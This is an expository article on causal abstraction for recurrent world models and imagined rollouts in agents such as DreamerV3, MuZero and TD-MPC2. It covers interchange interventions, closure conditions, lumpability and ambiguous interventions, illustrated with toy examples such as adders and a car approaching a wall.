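# Causal abstraction over time in recurrent world models and imagined rollouts

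## Background: recurrent world models, imagined rollouts and causal abstraction

A world model is a learned network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. Agents that play video games or control simulated robots use these networks to estimate an action's effects without trying it. Many world models are recurrent, meaning they carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. A recurrent model can also run without new observations by using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. This produces an imagined rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon, $H$. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" only for a sequence of events in the real environment and "rollout" only for a simulated one. This convention is worth keeping because the two are easy to confuse.

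People who study these agents want to be able to say things such as "it braked because it expected to crash". But nothing inside the network is labelled "crash", and an expectation of a crash, if there is one, may be spread over many of the thousands of numbers at each step and over several steps. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal account of a complicated system is correct. Roughly, the account is correct if changing something in it and changing the corresponding thing in the system lead to corresponding results. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, brains, epidemics and neural networks. Recurrent world models add a complication, because whatever one finds in the hidden state at one step has to be found again at the next.

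### DreamerV3 and its two-part state

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns to play games and control simulated robots. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The agent consists of a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses actions.

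At each step $t$ the world model holds a state in two parts, $h_t$ and $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \quad \text{(posterior)}$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{(prior)}$$

A recurrent network $f$ computes the deterministic part, $h_t$, from the previous state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$. This part is large, with 8,192 units in the 200-million-parameter version described in the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). The part $z_t$ is a random sample of discrete codes, drawn from one of two distributions. When an observation $x_t$ is available, such as a video frame, an encoder $q$ combines it with $h_t$ to give the posterior distribution over $z_t$. The prior $p$ gives a distribution from $h_t$ alone, which amounts to a prediction of what the encoder would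 have produced.

Training pulls the prior towards the posterior by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty has no effect when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so a small gap between the two can remain. DreamerV3 also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into both, so neither ever gives all its probability to one outcome. In experiments, two rollouts from the same state with the same actions can therefore differ by chance alone.

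Smaller networks use both $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the observation. The critic takes the same inputs and predicts the value of the state, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted.

An imagined rollout starts from a state that the model computed using real, stored observations. The actor samples an action, and $f$ computes the next $h$. The encoder has no frame to process, so the next $z$ comes from the prior. Reward, continuation and value are predicted from the new state, and the cycle repeats. Hafner and colleagues list an imagination horizon of 15 in their table of settings and a prediction horizon of 16 in the text; the two agree if the 16 includes the starting state.

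A 15-step rollout is short compared with the period over which rewards count towards the agent's objective. The discount factor is 0.997 per step, so a reward 333 steps away still keeps more than a third of its weight. If rewards arrived at a constant rate, only about 4 per cent of the discounted total would fall inside the rollout. The critic's value estimates account for the rest. A crash 40 steps away could therefore lower the predicted value of a state even if no training rollout ever contained a crash. The model can also produce longer rollouts. Given 5 frames of a maze or a four-legged robot and the full list of actions, it predicted 45 more frames without further image input.

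### When the rollouts happen

DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts only during training. The actor learns from them, and the critic learns mostly from them and partly from replayed experience. When the agent acts, Hafner and colleagues write, it samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead". At each real step, $f$ updates $h_t$, the encoder processes the new frame, and the actor maps the result to an action; the prior is not used. *Dreamer 4*, the successor that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, also learns its behaviour inside its world model.

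"The agent braked because it imagined a crash" can be true of DreamerV3 only as a statement about training, when imagined crashes changed the actor's weights so that they now produce braking in states like the present one. A researcher can start a rollout from the present state and find that it ends in a crash. That rollout may be a good guide to what the model has learned, but the agent never used it, so deleting it would not change the action.

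The sentence means something else for MuZero, an agent that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero encodes past observations into a hidden state $s^0$. A dynamics function then takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, and a prediction function gives a policy and a value for each state reached. To choose a move, the agent runs a tree search over these hypothetical futures, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, and samples an action in proportion to how often the search visited it. The rollouts are causally upstream of the action, since altering one can change the visit counts and therefore the move.

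An agent that plans before every move may still make many moves that it would have made without planning. MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, when the move comes from the policy network alone. Extra simulations brought only slight gains, which levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training. Planning made much more difference in Go.

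TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, also plans at decision time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest model-based agents of its kind in the mid-2020s. The agent encodes the current observation into a latent state, samples many action sequences, and rolls each one forward through the learned dynamics (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023). It scores each sequence by adding the discounted sum of predicted rewards to a learned estimate of the value at the end. It then moves its sampling distribution towards the high-scoring sequences, repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, and executes only the first action. Some candidate sequences come from a learned policy, and each search starts from the previous step's solution shifted by one, so an action may also depend partly on that earlier plan.

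The right experiment for testing the claim about the crash depends on these differences. For MuZero or TD-MPC2, one can edit the hidden states inside the search and see whether the action changes. For DreamerV3, one would have to edit the rollouts during training and compare the resulting actors, which takes far more compute. Editing $h_t$ while DreamerV3 is acting may well change its behaviour, but that shows how the actor uses its current state and isn't evidence about imagination.

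### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model (also called a structural causal model) as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants chosen by the experimenter. Those variables no longer depend on their usual causes, but their new values still affect the variables downstream.

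A neural network already fits this definition, with each unit's activity as a variable and the weights and activation functions as the mechanisms. In a sense, then, a complete causal account of any network is already available. Geiger and colleagues make this point, but add that the account is of little use to a human reader because it consists only of vectors, weights and activation functions. The goal is a shorter causal model, in terms that people understand, with some assurance that it is accurate and not merely plausible.

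*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feedforward network that receives three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$. As a causal model, this hypothesis has an intermediate variable $S = x + y$, a variable $w = z$ that passes the third digit along, and an output $S + w$. The hypothesis also needs to specify where the network represents $S$ and $w$. For example, one group of units, $L_1$, might hold $S$, and another group, $L_2$, might hold $w$.

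The alignment map, $\tau$, makes this correspondence exact. In the version given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, it assigns a group of network variables to each high-level variable, along with a rule that turns the activity of the group into a value, and it ignores the units left over. The simple model is then a causal abstraction of the network if

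$$\tau(\text{network run under intervention } i) = \text{simple model run under } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a high-level counterpart $\omega(i)$. One may intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then run the simple model, and the two routes must end in the same place.

Many interventions on a network have no counterpart in the high-level model. If an experimenter fills $L_1$ with arbitrary numbers, they may not correspond to any sum of two digits. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using activity that the network itself produced. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, say $(4, 5, 6)$, and records the activity at $L_1$. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, say $(1, 2, 3)$, but overwrites $L_1$ with the recorded activity and lets the computation finish. Without the intervention,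 the network would output 6. If $L_1$ holds the sum of the first two digits, the network should now output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$.

A single successful swap is weak evidence, because a different hypothesis can predict the same output. Suppose that $L_1$ actually holds $y + z$ and that the network adds $x$ afterwards. The swap then gives $1 + 5 + 6$, which is also 12. Changing the source to $(4, 5, 9)$ separates the two hypotheses, since the predicted output is still 12 under the proposed account but 15 under the alternative. A full test covers every ordered pair of inputs, or a million pairs for three digits. In larger systems, experimenters have to sample.

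Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's. When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the measure is just how often the two models' outputs agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score on all variables as showing that every possible intervention has the same effect at both levels. That interpretation depends on which interventions one counts and how freely one may choose $\tau$. One can check it on systems whose correct explanation is known in advance.

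### Variables spread over many units

So far each high-level variable had its own group of units. Trained networks are seldom so tidy. The preprint by Geiger and colleagues contains a two-unit case in which the problem is easy to see. The network takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

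Suppose the base input is $(0, 1)$, the source input is $(1, 0)$, and we transfer only the value of $x_1$. The simple model predicts an output of 1, because both inputs would then be 1. Swapping the unit $y_1$ gives the network the activity $(0.94, 0.94)$, which corresponds to no pair of binary inputs, and the output stays at 0. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the coordinate for $x_1$, and rotate back, the output is 1, as predicted. The simple model was therefore a correct account of the network, and the first experiment failed because it swapped values in the wrong coordinates.

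Distributed alignment search finds the right coordinates in a trained network by learning a rotation that is not known in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which replaced a brute-force search over groups of units with gradient descent. The procedure performs interchange interventions in a rotated space, compares the network's outputs with those the simple model predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a slightly more general form, in which any learnable invertible function can replace the rotation. The transformed state splits into one subspace for each high-level variable and a remainder for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In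 the original method, the experimenter had to find by hand how many dimensions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that manual choice with a learned mask.

A good alignment does not rule out a finer one. The original experiments found perfect alignments for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but further analysis showed that the aligned representation decomposed into representations of the words' identities. The same experiments found a representation of simple equality that did not decompose in this way.

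### Reading a quantity and using it

An easier way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's activity. If a probe can recover the distance to the nearest wall from $h_t$, then $h_t$ contains that distance in some form, but this doesn't show that anything in the agent depends on it.

Geiger and colleagues use another adder to prove that a network can compute the exact intermediate sum a proposed account calls for without using it to produce the output. The network's three hidden units compute $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers the intermediate sum $x + y$ on every input. But replacing that unit's value on $(1, 2, 3)$ with its value on $(4, 5, 6)$ leaves the output at 6.

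The state of a world model is especially likely to contain information that the actor doesn't use. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct observations from its state, and Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depends mainly on this reconstruction signal and much less on predicting reward and value. The state therefore carries a lot of detail about the scene, and the actor may use only some of it. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, lists using probes as evidence about planning among the common evaluation mistakes, because a state can suffice for predicting observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Probes are a reasonable way to find candidate variables, but only an intervention shows whether a candidate has a causal effect, and in a recurrent model that effect may appear only several steps later.

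### Explanation error and world-model error

Explanation error is the mismatch between a simple account of a network and the network itself. To measure it, one intervenes on both in corresponding ways and checks whether they still agree, which doesn't require running the environment. World-model error is the mismatch between the network's predictions and what the environment does when the agent takes the same actions. Measuring it doesn't require an explanation of the network.

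How we can measure a world model's error depends on what the model predicts. DreamerV3 has a decoder, so its imagined frames can be compared with real ones. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, but its predicted latent states can be compared with encodings of the observations that actually arrived, as they are during training. This comparison can't detect errors in anything the encoder discards. MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to states of the environment, so a tester can check only its predicted rewards, values and policies. Agreement with recorded data is also limited evidence because, as Kim points out, a model that fits observed transitions may have learned correlations among events without learning what would happen under other actions.

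Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, describe how a model that was accurate in training can fail when the background, lighting or camera position later changes. The unfamiliar images pushed the encoder's output outside the range that the dynamics model had learned to handle, and the deviation grew as the model fed its own states forward. TD-MPC2 averaged 599 points on a set of simulated control tasks under such changes, while a variant trained to keep its latent predictions stable averaged 778. A correct explanation of the original TD-MPC2 would have to reproduce the errors in its rollouts.

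The adder shows that the two errors are independent. Suppose training went slightly wrong and the network outputs $x + y + z + 1$. The account "add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$ and 1" can match the network after every swap, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, even though the network gets the sum wrong on every input. Now suppose the experimenter, knowing how addition works, tests the account "add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$". It scores zero, although it correctly describes which digits the network combines first. The same problem arises for anyone who uses the true rules of an environment as the hypothesis about a world model's internals. A low score may mean that the network works in some other way, or that it works in this way but has learned one of the rules wrongly.

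## Theory: matching high-level variables to states at different times

A recurrent network reuses the same units at every step, so "set this unit to 3" is incomplete until someone names the step. Unrolling the recurrence solves this. Let $h_t$ stand for everything the world model carries from step $t$ to the next. For DreamerV3 that includes the sampled codes $z_t$ as well as the deterministic part. Let $F$ be the function that updates this state. A rollout of $H$ steps is then a causal model with $H+1$ copies of the state:

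$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, a_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$$

Each copy is a separate variable that an experimenter can intervene on independently, but all copies after the first share one mechanism. Arrows run only forward in time, so the unrolled model has no cycles even when every unit in the network feeds into every other. If the world model samples, the random draws become extra inputs, and $F$ is deterministic once the experimenter fixes them.

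Causal models in general can be treated the same way. In *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) compute every variable from the values one step earlier. They also assign each intervention a time, so that $Y(n) \leftarrow y$ sets $Y$ to $y$ at step $n$ and leaves it free at other steps. In one of their examples, a drug cures a patient only after doses on two consecutive days, so a patient who takes it every other day never recovers. The cure depends on two earlier days, while the update rule uses only one, but they prove that models with longer delays are equivalent to models with one-step delays. In this example, adding a variable that records yesterday's dose is enough. A high-level account of a world model can handle memory in the same way, so it loses nothing by using only the previous step.

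### The one-step condition

Suppose the high-level account has a variable $C_t$ at each step, such as the time left before a crash, and a rule $G$ that computes the next value from the present value and the action. The alignment map $\tau$ turns a hidden state into a value of $C$. The account matches the network over one step if

$$\tau(F(h, a)) = G(\tau(h), a)$$

for every state $h$ and action $a$. Stepping and then translating must give the same result as translating and then stepping. A variable that meets this condition for some $G$ is closed: its next value depends on its present value and the action, and on nothing else in the hidden state. To refute closure, one needs only two states with the same $C$ that move, under the same action, to states with different $C$. No choice of $G$ could then be right for both.

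Agreement over one step gives agreement at every horizon, by induction. Start the high-level model at $C_0 = \tau(h_0)$. If $C_t = \tau(h_t)$ at some step, then

$$C_{t+1} = G(C_t, a_t) = G(\tau(h_t), a_t) = \tau(F(h_t, a_t)) = \tau(h_{t+1}),$$

so the two models still agree one step later, and so on up to step $H$. An edit doesn't break the argument. If an experimenter overwrites $h_k$ with a state $h'$, the corresponding high-level intervention sets $C_k$ to $\tau(h')$, and the induction starts again from there. If the condition holds only approximately, the mismatches can build up from step to step.

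The induction requires the closure condition to hold on a set of states that contains the starting states and the edited ones and that $F$ maps into itself. The states visited in ordinary rollouts may not be enough, because they are a small part of the space of possible hidden states and an edited state may lie outside them. Closure also concerns only $C$, so a variable that always equals 7 satisfies it but explains nothing. If the account is meant to predict rewards, the predicted reward must also depend on the hidden state only through $\tau(h)$.

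Most definitions of causal abstraction require less than this. They compare the two models' overall results under matching interventions without checking each mechanism. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter "mechanism-level" version, in which each high-level mechanism must agree, after translation, with the part of the low-level model that implements it. For an unrolled rollout with one variable per step, this amounts to the one-step condition. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter standard. Recurrent models are convenient to check because the same $F$ acts at every step.

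### Time to impact

Take a toy world model whose hidden state consists of a car's position $p$, measured as the distance left to a wall, and its speed $v$ towards the wall. The high-level variable is the time to impact, $c = p/v$. At constant speed, each step reduces $p$ by $v$. The states $(6, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ both have $c = 3$. They move to $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, which both have $c = 2$. In general

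$$c' = \frac{p - v}{v} = c - 1,$$

so $c$ is closed, and "subtract one" is a complete account of it until the car reaches the wall.

Now let the speed rise by 1 at each step. The same two states move to $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$, where $c$ is 1.33 and 1. The rule has become

$$c' = \frac{p - v}{v + 1} = (c - 1)\,\frac{v}{v + 1},$$

which contains $v$. So $c$ is no longer closed, although a probe could read it off the state as easily as before. Adding $v$ to the high-level model restores closure. In the toy model that just gives back the whole state, but two variables would still be a drastic simplification of a network with thousands of units.

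One could also choose a better variable, the actual number of steps to impact, $n$. An accelerating car at $(6, 2)$ covers 2, 3 and then 4 units of distance, so it hits the wall in its third step. A car at $(3, 1)$ covers 1 and then 2, so it hits the wall in its second. $n$ therefore differs between the two states, and it always falls by one per step. This closure is easy to obtain, however, because the time until a given event falls by one per step in any deterministic system without actions. Computing $n$ from a hidden state also means running the dynamics forward inside $\tau$, which is one way an over-flexible map can perform computation that the network is supposed to perform.

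A dataset can make a variable look closed when it isn't. If every recorded rollout of the accelerating car starts at speed 1, the speed at step $t$ is $t + 1$ in all of them, and $c_{t+1} = (c_t - 1)(t+1)/(t+2)$ holds exactly. A researcher who fits a separate rule at each step will then predict $c$ perfectly without using speed. These rules can fail when a state from one step is inserted at another. For example, the state $(6, 2)$ from step 1 of one rollout could replace $(3, 1)$ at step 0 of another. The value of $c$ is still 3, so the rule for step 0 predicts that the next value will be 1, but it is 1.33.

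Closure under each action also does not guarantee closure when the actor chooses the actions. In the constant-speed example, we can add an action that halves the speed after the car has moved. This action takes $c$ to $2(c - 1)$, so $c$ is closed under both coasting and slowing down. Suppose the actor slows down whenever the speed is 2 or more. The states $(6, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ both have $c = 3$, but the car slows down from the first to $(4, 1)$, where $c = 4$, and coasts from the second to $(2, 1)$, where $c = 2$. The future of $c$ now depends on $v$ because the actor's choice does. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the action sequence in advance. Otherwise the high-level model has to include whatever the actor responds to.

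### Lumpability and bisimulation

Closure has an older relative in the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. A chain is lumpable for a given grouping of its states if the chance of moving into any group is the same from every state within the present group. The groups then form a Markov chain themselves. In a deterministic model these chances are all 0 or 1, and lumpability under each action is the same thing as the one-step condition, with $\tau$ assigning each state to its group. For a world model that samples, such as DreamerV3, the natural version of the condition is the probabilistic one:

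$$P(\tau(h_{t+1}) = c' \mid h_t = h,\, a_t = a) \ \text{ depends on } h \text{ only through } \tau(h)$$

The induction goes through as before, with distributions over $C$ in place of single values.

Some chains are lumpable only from certain starting distributions. The cars that all start at speed 1 are an example, if the rule may change with the step. This weaker property is enough for forecasting, but an edit can put the network into a state that the starting distribution would never produce. An account that must hold under interventions therefore needs lumpability from every starting distribution.

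Bisimulation also requires outputs to match. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate output, such as a reward, and every action takes them to bisimilar states. If transitions are random, each action must instead give both states the same probability of reaching each class of bisimilar states. For a finite deterministic system, one can find the coarsest such grouping by first grouping states by output, then splitting any group whose members move to different groups under the same action, until no group needs splitting.

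For the accelerating car, with no actions and "crashed or not" as the only output, the first grouping separates crashed states from the rest. The next round splits off the states that crash in one step, and the round after that splits off those that crash in two. The procedure ends at $n$, the number of steps to impact, and never produces $p/v$. Bisimulation could therefore be useful in interpretability for finding which distinctions a closed account needs to predict a given output. But the grouping may be far too fine for a person to use, and bisimulation doesn't show how the network encodes it.

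### Moving a distributed variable whole

An interchange intervention on $c$ needs care because neither $p$ nor $v$ alone determines $c$. Suppose the base is $(6, 2)$ and the source is $(3, 1)$. Both have $c = 3$, so the high-level model predicts that transferring $c$ will change nothing. Copying only $p$ gives $(3, 2)$, with $c = 1.5$, and the network behaves as if the crash would come in half the time, although $c$ was 3 in both runs. The error comes from copying $p$ without $v$, since "subtract one" is still the correct account at constant speed.

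*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a general rule for which low-level interventions have a high-level counterpart. The rule takes all the low-level states compatible with an intervention and uses $\tau$ to map them to high-level states. The intervention has a counterpart only if the resulting set contains exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention. The paper applies the rule to an object whose low-level variables are velocity, height and mass, and whose high-level variables are kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height are still free, so the rule pairs it with the empty intervention, which sets no high-level variable. Yet for an object with a particular velocity and height, changing the mass changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern resolve this conflict by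 disallowing interventions on mass alone and keeping those that set all three variables together. Setting $p$ alone creates the same conflict, because every value of $c$ remains possible, yet $c$ changes in any particular run.

The simplest way to transfer all of $c$ is to copy both $p$ and $v$, but this replaces the entire state. Transferring $c$ while keeping part of the base state requires a swap in other coordinates, as with the rotated binary inputs. A rotation would not work here because $c$ is a ratio, so a search for this variable would need the nonlinear form of distributed alignment search.

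There is more than one suitable set of coordinates. Let the base be $(6, 2)$ again and the source be $(8, 4)$, where $c = 2$. Copying the whole state gives $(8, 4)$. Replacing the base's $c$ with the source's gives $(4, 2)$ if we keep the base's speed and $(6, 3)$ if we keep its position. All three states have $c = 2$. At constant speed, $c$ then falls to 1 in every case, but if the speed rises by 1, it falls to 0.8, 0.67 and 0.75 respectively. So when $c$ is closed, its future does not depend on how an experimenter sets it, but when closure fails, "set $c$ to 2" has no single effect.

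### Which steps a variable covers

Geiger and colleagues define an alignment so that its groups of low-level variables cannot overlap. The definition does not specify how to distribute the copies of the hidden state in an unrolled rollout among these groups.

The strictest choice assigns $C_t$ to $h_t$ with the same $\tau$ and $G$ at every step. It yields predictions for untested steps and for transplants across time, such as inserting a state from step 3 at step 10, so it can be tested in more ways than the alternatives.

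A looser choice gives each step its own map and rule, so that the condition becomes $\tau_{t+1}(F(h,a)) = G_t(\tau_t(h), a)$. The induction still works, but only for the steps that have maps. Maps fitted to steps 0 to 15 don't define a high-level state at step 16. Some networks require separate maps. Suppose a network stores a number $m$ in two units and rotates the pair by a quarter turn at each step, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. Starting from $(m, 0)$, the state passes through $(0, m)$, $(-m, 0)$ and $(0, -m)$ and returns to $(m, 0)$. In the high-level account, $m$ stays the same. Separate maps recover this account by reading $x$ at step 0, $y$ at step 1, $-x$ at step 2 and $-y$ at step 3. A shared map can't recover it, because the state $(1, 0)$ stands for $m = 1$ at step 0 and for $m = -1$ at step 2. If the network also kept a clock in its state, a shared map could use the clock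 to choose the correct reading.

The same network does have a shared map for anyone who looks only at every fourth step, since four quarter turns bring the pair back to where it started. More generally, one high-level step can stand for $k$ low-level steps:

$$\tau(F^k(h;\, a_1, \dots, a_k)) = G(\tau(h), (a_1, \dots, a_k)),$$

where $F^k$ applies $F$ once for each action in turn. A variable that is closed over single steps is closed over $k$ steps as well, but the rotating pair shows that the reverse is false. An account of this kind has no variables for the states in between, so it makes no prediction about an edit to one of them. Its rule $G$ also has to take a sequence of $k$ actions as input, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with $k$.

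Geiger and colleagues take this kind of step in their analysis of bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. They drop the variables for individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass. The resulting model gives the correct list after each pass but omits the steps within it.

Finally, a variable can cover a block of steps, as in "the car brakes at some point between steps 3 and 6". Because groups can't overlap, the next block has to start at step 7, which rules out sliding averages and any speed computed from pairs of neighbouring positions. Intervening on a block means setting every state in it, which cuts the causal links inside the block. Picking the states one by one may create a history that $F$ could never produce, but copying the whole block from a single source run avoids this.

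For a claim such as "the agent expects to crash", I think the shared map is the right starting hypothesis only because it is the easiest to refute.

### Predicted return and ambiguous interventions

The predicted return of an imagined rollout is a natural high-level variable, since it bears directly on what the agent will prefer. It is a sum over steps:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^H\, \hat{V}(h_H),$$

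where $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward predicted at step $t$, $\hat{V}(h_H)$ is the value predicted for the final state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Leave out the discounting and suppose that three rewards of 1, 2 and 1 and a final value of 4 give a total of 8. An experimenter who wants to "set the predicted return to 10" can add 2 to the first reward, add 2 to the final value, or add 5 in one place and subtract 3 in another. If the experimenter makes the change by editing hidden states, the options differ even more, because an early edit alters every later state and an edit to the last state alters none before it.

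Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse the same difficulty with total cholesterol. In their hypothetical example, LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and a "medium" total means that one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. They call the intervention "set total cholesterol to medium" ambiguous, and suggest either reporting the whole range of effects, with a probability for each way of carrying it out, or answering "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce a single figure, and no one could tell from the trial that the figure depended on which treatment the doctors had used. Similarly, an experimenter who always raises the predicted return by the same edit at the last step of a rollout would get a repeatable number, but could not tell from it that the result depended on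 the choice of edit.

Setting a sum has a determinate effect on an outcome that depends only on the sum. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a probability of 0.3 at the medium level. Setting the total then has a determinate effect on heart disease, though still not on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, TD-MPC2's planner ranks candidate action sequences by their total score, so if an experimenter changes only the numbers that enter the score, every way of reaching 10 has the same effect on the ranking. This is not guaranteed if the experimenter edits the hidden states.

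*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces ambiguity to the lack of an exact transformation between the low-level and high-level models. A transformation is exact if matching interventions always give the same distribution over the high-level variables and the matching preserves order. Preserving order means that if one low-level intervention extends another, its high-level counterpart extends the other's counterpart. Sums can easily violate the order requirement. In one of the paper's examples, $X_1$ always equals 1 and the high-level variable is $X_1 + X_2$. Setting $X_2$ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1. Setting $X_1$ to 0 as well extends the low-level intervention, but it corresponds to setting the sum to 0, which contradicts the earlier high-level intervention. Likewise, editing the predicted reward at one step, and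 then also at another, would set the same return to two different values.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a positive result for linear models. If each low-level cause has the same total effect on the low-level outcomes, one may replace the causes by their average and the outcomes by theirs. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, extend the idea to causes at different times, which need different weights. Consider two quantities that evolve by

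$$X_{t+1} = 0.5\,X_t + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_{t+1} = X_t + 0.5\,Y_t + \text{noise}.$$

When the influence of $X$ on $Y$ halves with each further step, the right summary of the past is $X_{t-1} + 0.5X_{t-2} + 0.25X_{t-3} + \dots$ An intervention on the whole series $X$ affects $Y_t$ only through this weighted sum, so adding 1 to $X_{t-1}$ has the same effect as adding 2 to $X_{t-2}$. An unweighted average of $X$ would be ambiguous, because two series with the same average can have different effects on $Y_t$. In a world model the update is nonlinear and such weights may not exist, so experimenters have to test whether a given sum has determinate effects by reaching the same total in several ways and comparing the results.

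### One-shot edits and held variables

A one-shot edit changes $h_k$ and then lets $F$ run unchanged. Its high-level counterpart sets $C_k$ and lets $G$ compute the rest. Holding a variable means resetting it at every step from $k$ onwards. In the toy model of a car at constant speed, setting $c$ to 5 once gives the sequence 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Holding $c$ at 5, which would require pushing the car back after every step, gives 5 forever, so the car never crashes.

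The two-variable system of Janzing and colleagues shows how much the results can differ. Raising $X$ by 1 at a single step raises $Y$ by 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 over the next four steps, after which the effect fades. Keeping $X$ higher by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. Regressing $Y_t$ on $X_t$ in observational data gives a coefficient of 0.67. Janzing and colleagues prove that a simple model with an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ can't match both the observed relation at one moment and the effect of holding $X$ fixed at all times. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which $X$ is fresh noise at every step and $Y_t$ is half of $X_{t-1}$ plus noise. $X$ causes $Y$, but the two are independent within each step, so probing one hidden state for both would find no relation between them.

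Holding a variable also hides its own dynamics. A held $C$ no longer follows $G$, so the experiment can show what $C$ does to other variables but not whether $G$ is right. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with a connected model, in which $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and an unconnected model, in which neither variable affects the other. Suppose the only interventions on the connected model set $X_1$, and the only interventions on the unconnected model set both variables to the same value. The two models then give the same results, and each is a transformation of the other even under a stricter version of exact transformation. Yet if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are one quantity at successive steps, only the connected model has memory. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by deriving the matching of interventions from $\tau$, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose it separately.

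Cinquini and colleagues define two interventions that are milder than a complete hold but also stay in force from a chosen time onward. An additive intervention adds a constant amount to a variable at every step, like an annual tax increase of 300 euros per household. A forcing intervention pulls the variable towards a target with a strength the experimenter chooses, and becomes a complete hold as the strength goes to infinity. In the linear systems they study, an additive intervention can't make a stable process unstable, because it leaves the dynamics unchanged. A forcing intervention changes the feedback, so stability has to be checked separately. Adding a fixed vector to a world model's hidden state at every step is an additive intervention, which differs from both a one-shot edit and a hold.

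### Cycles and equilibria

Held interventions, which fix variables at all times, let us interpret high-level models in which two variables cause each other. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a linear system that has constant noise and converges to fixed values, and let $\tau$ map the entire sequence of states to its limit. They prove that a causal model of the limits, which may contain cycles, is an exact transformation of the step-by-step model under these interventions.

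For example, let $x_{t+1} = 0.5y_t + 1$ and $y_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$. The limits satisfy $x = 0.5y + 1$ and $y = 0.5x$, so each depends on the other, and the solution is $x \approx 1.33$, $y \approx 0.67$. If $x$ is held at 2, $y$ settles at 1, which satisfies the second equation. Setting $x$ to 2 at only one time step doesn't change the limits, so the equilibrium model can't represent that edit or its temporary effects.

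Geiger and colleagues derive a cyclic model by merging variables across time. They first reduce bubble sort to one list per pass, then merge all the later passes of each list position into one variable, whose value is the position's whole history. The histories constrain one another in both directions, so the merged model has cycles, and its solutions are the valid runs of the algorithm. Finally, they replace each history with the value at which it settles, producing a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one without representing time. Gladyshev and colleagues do the reverse by running a cyclic model step by step, which turns each loop into a series of influences from one moment to the next.

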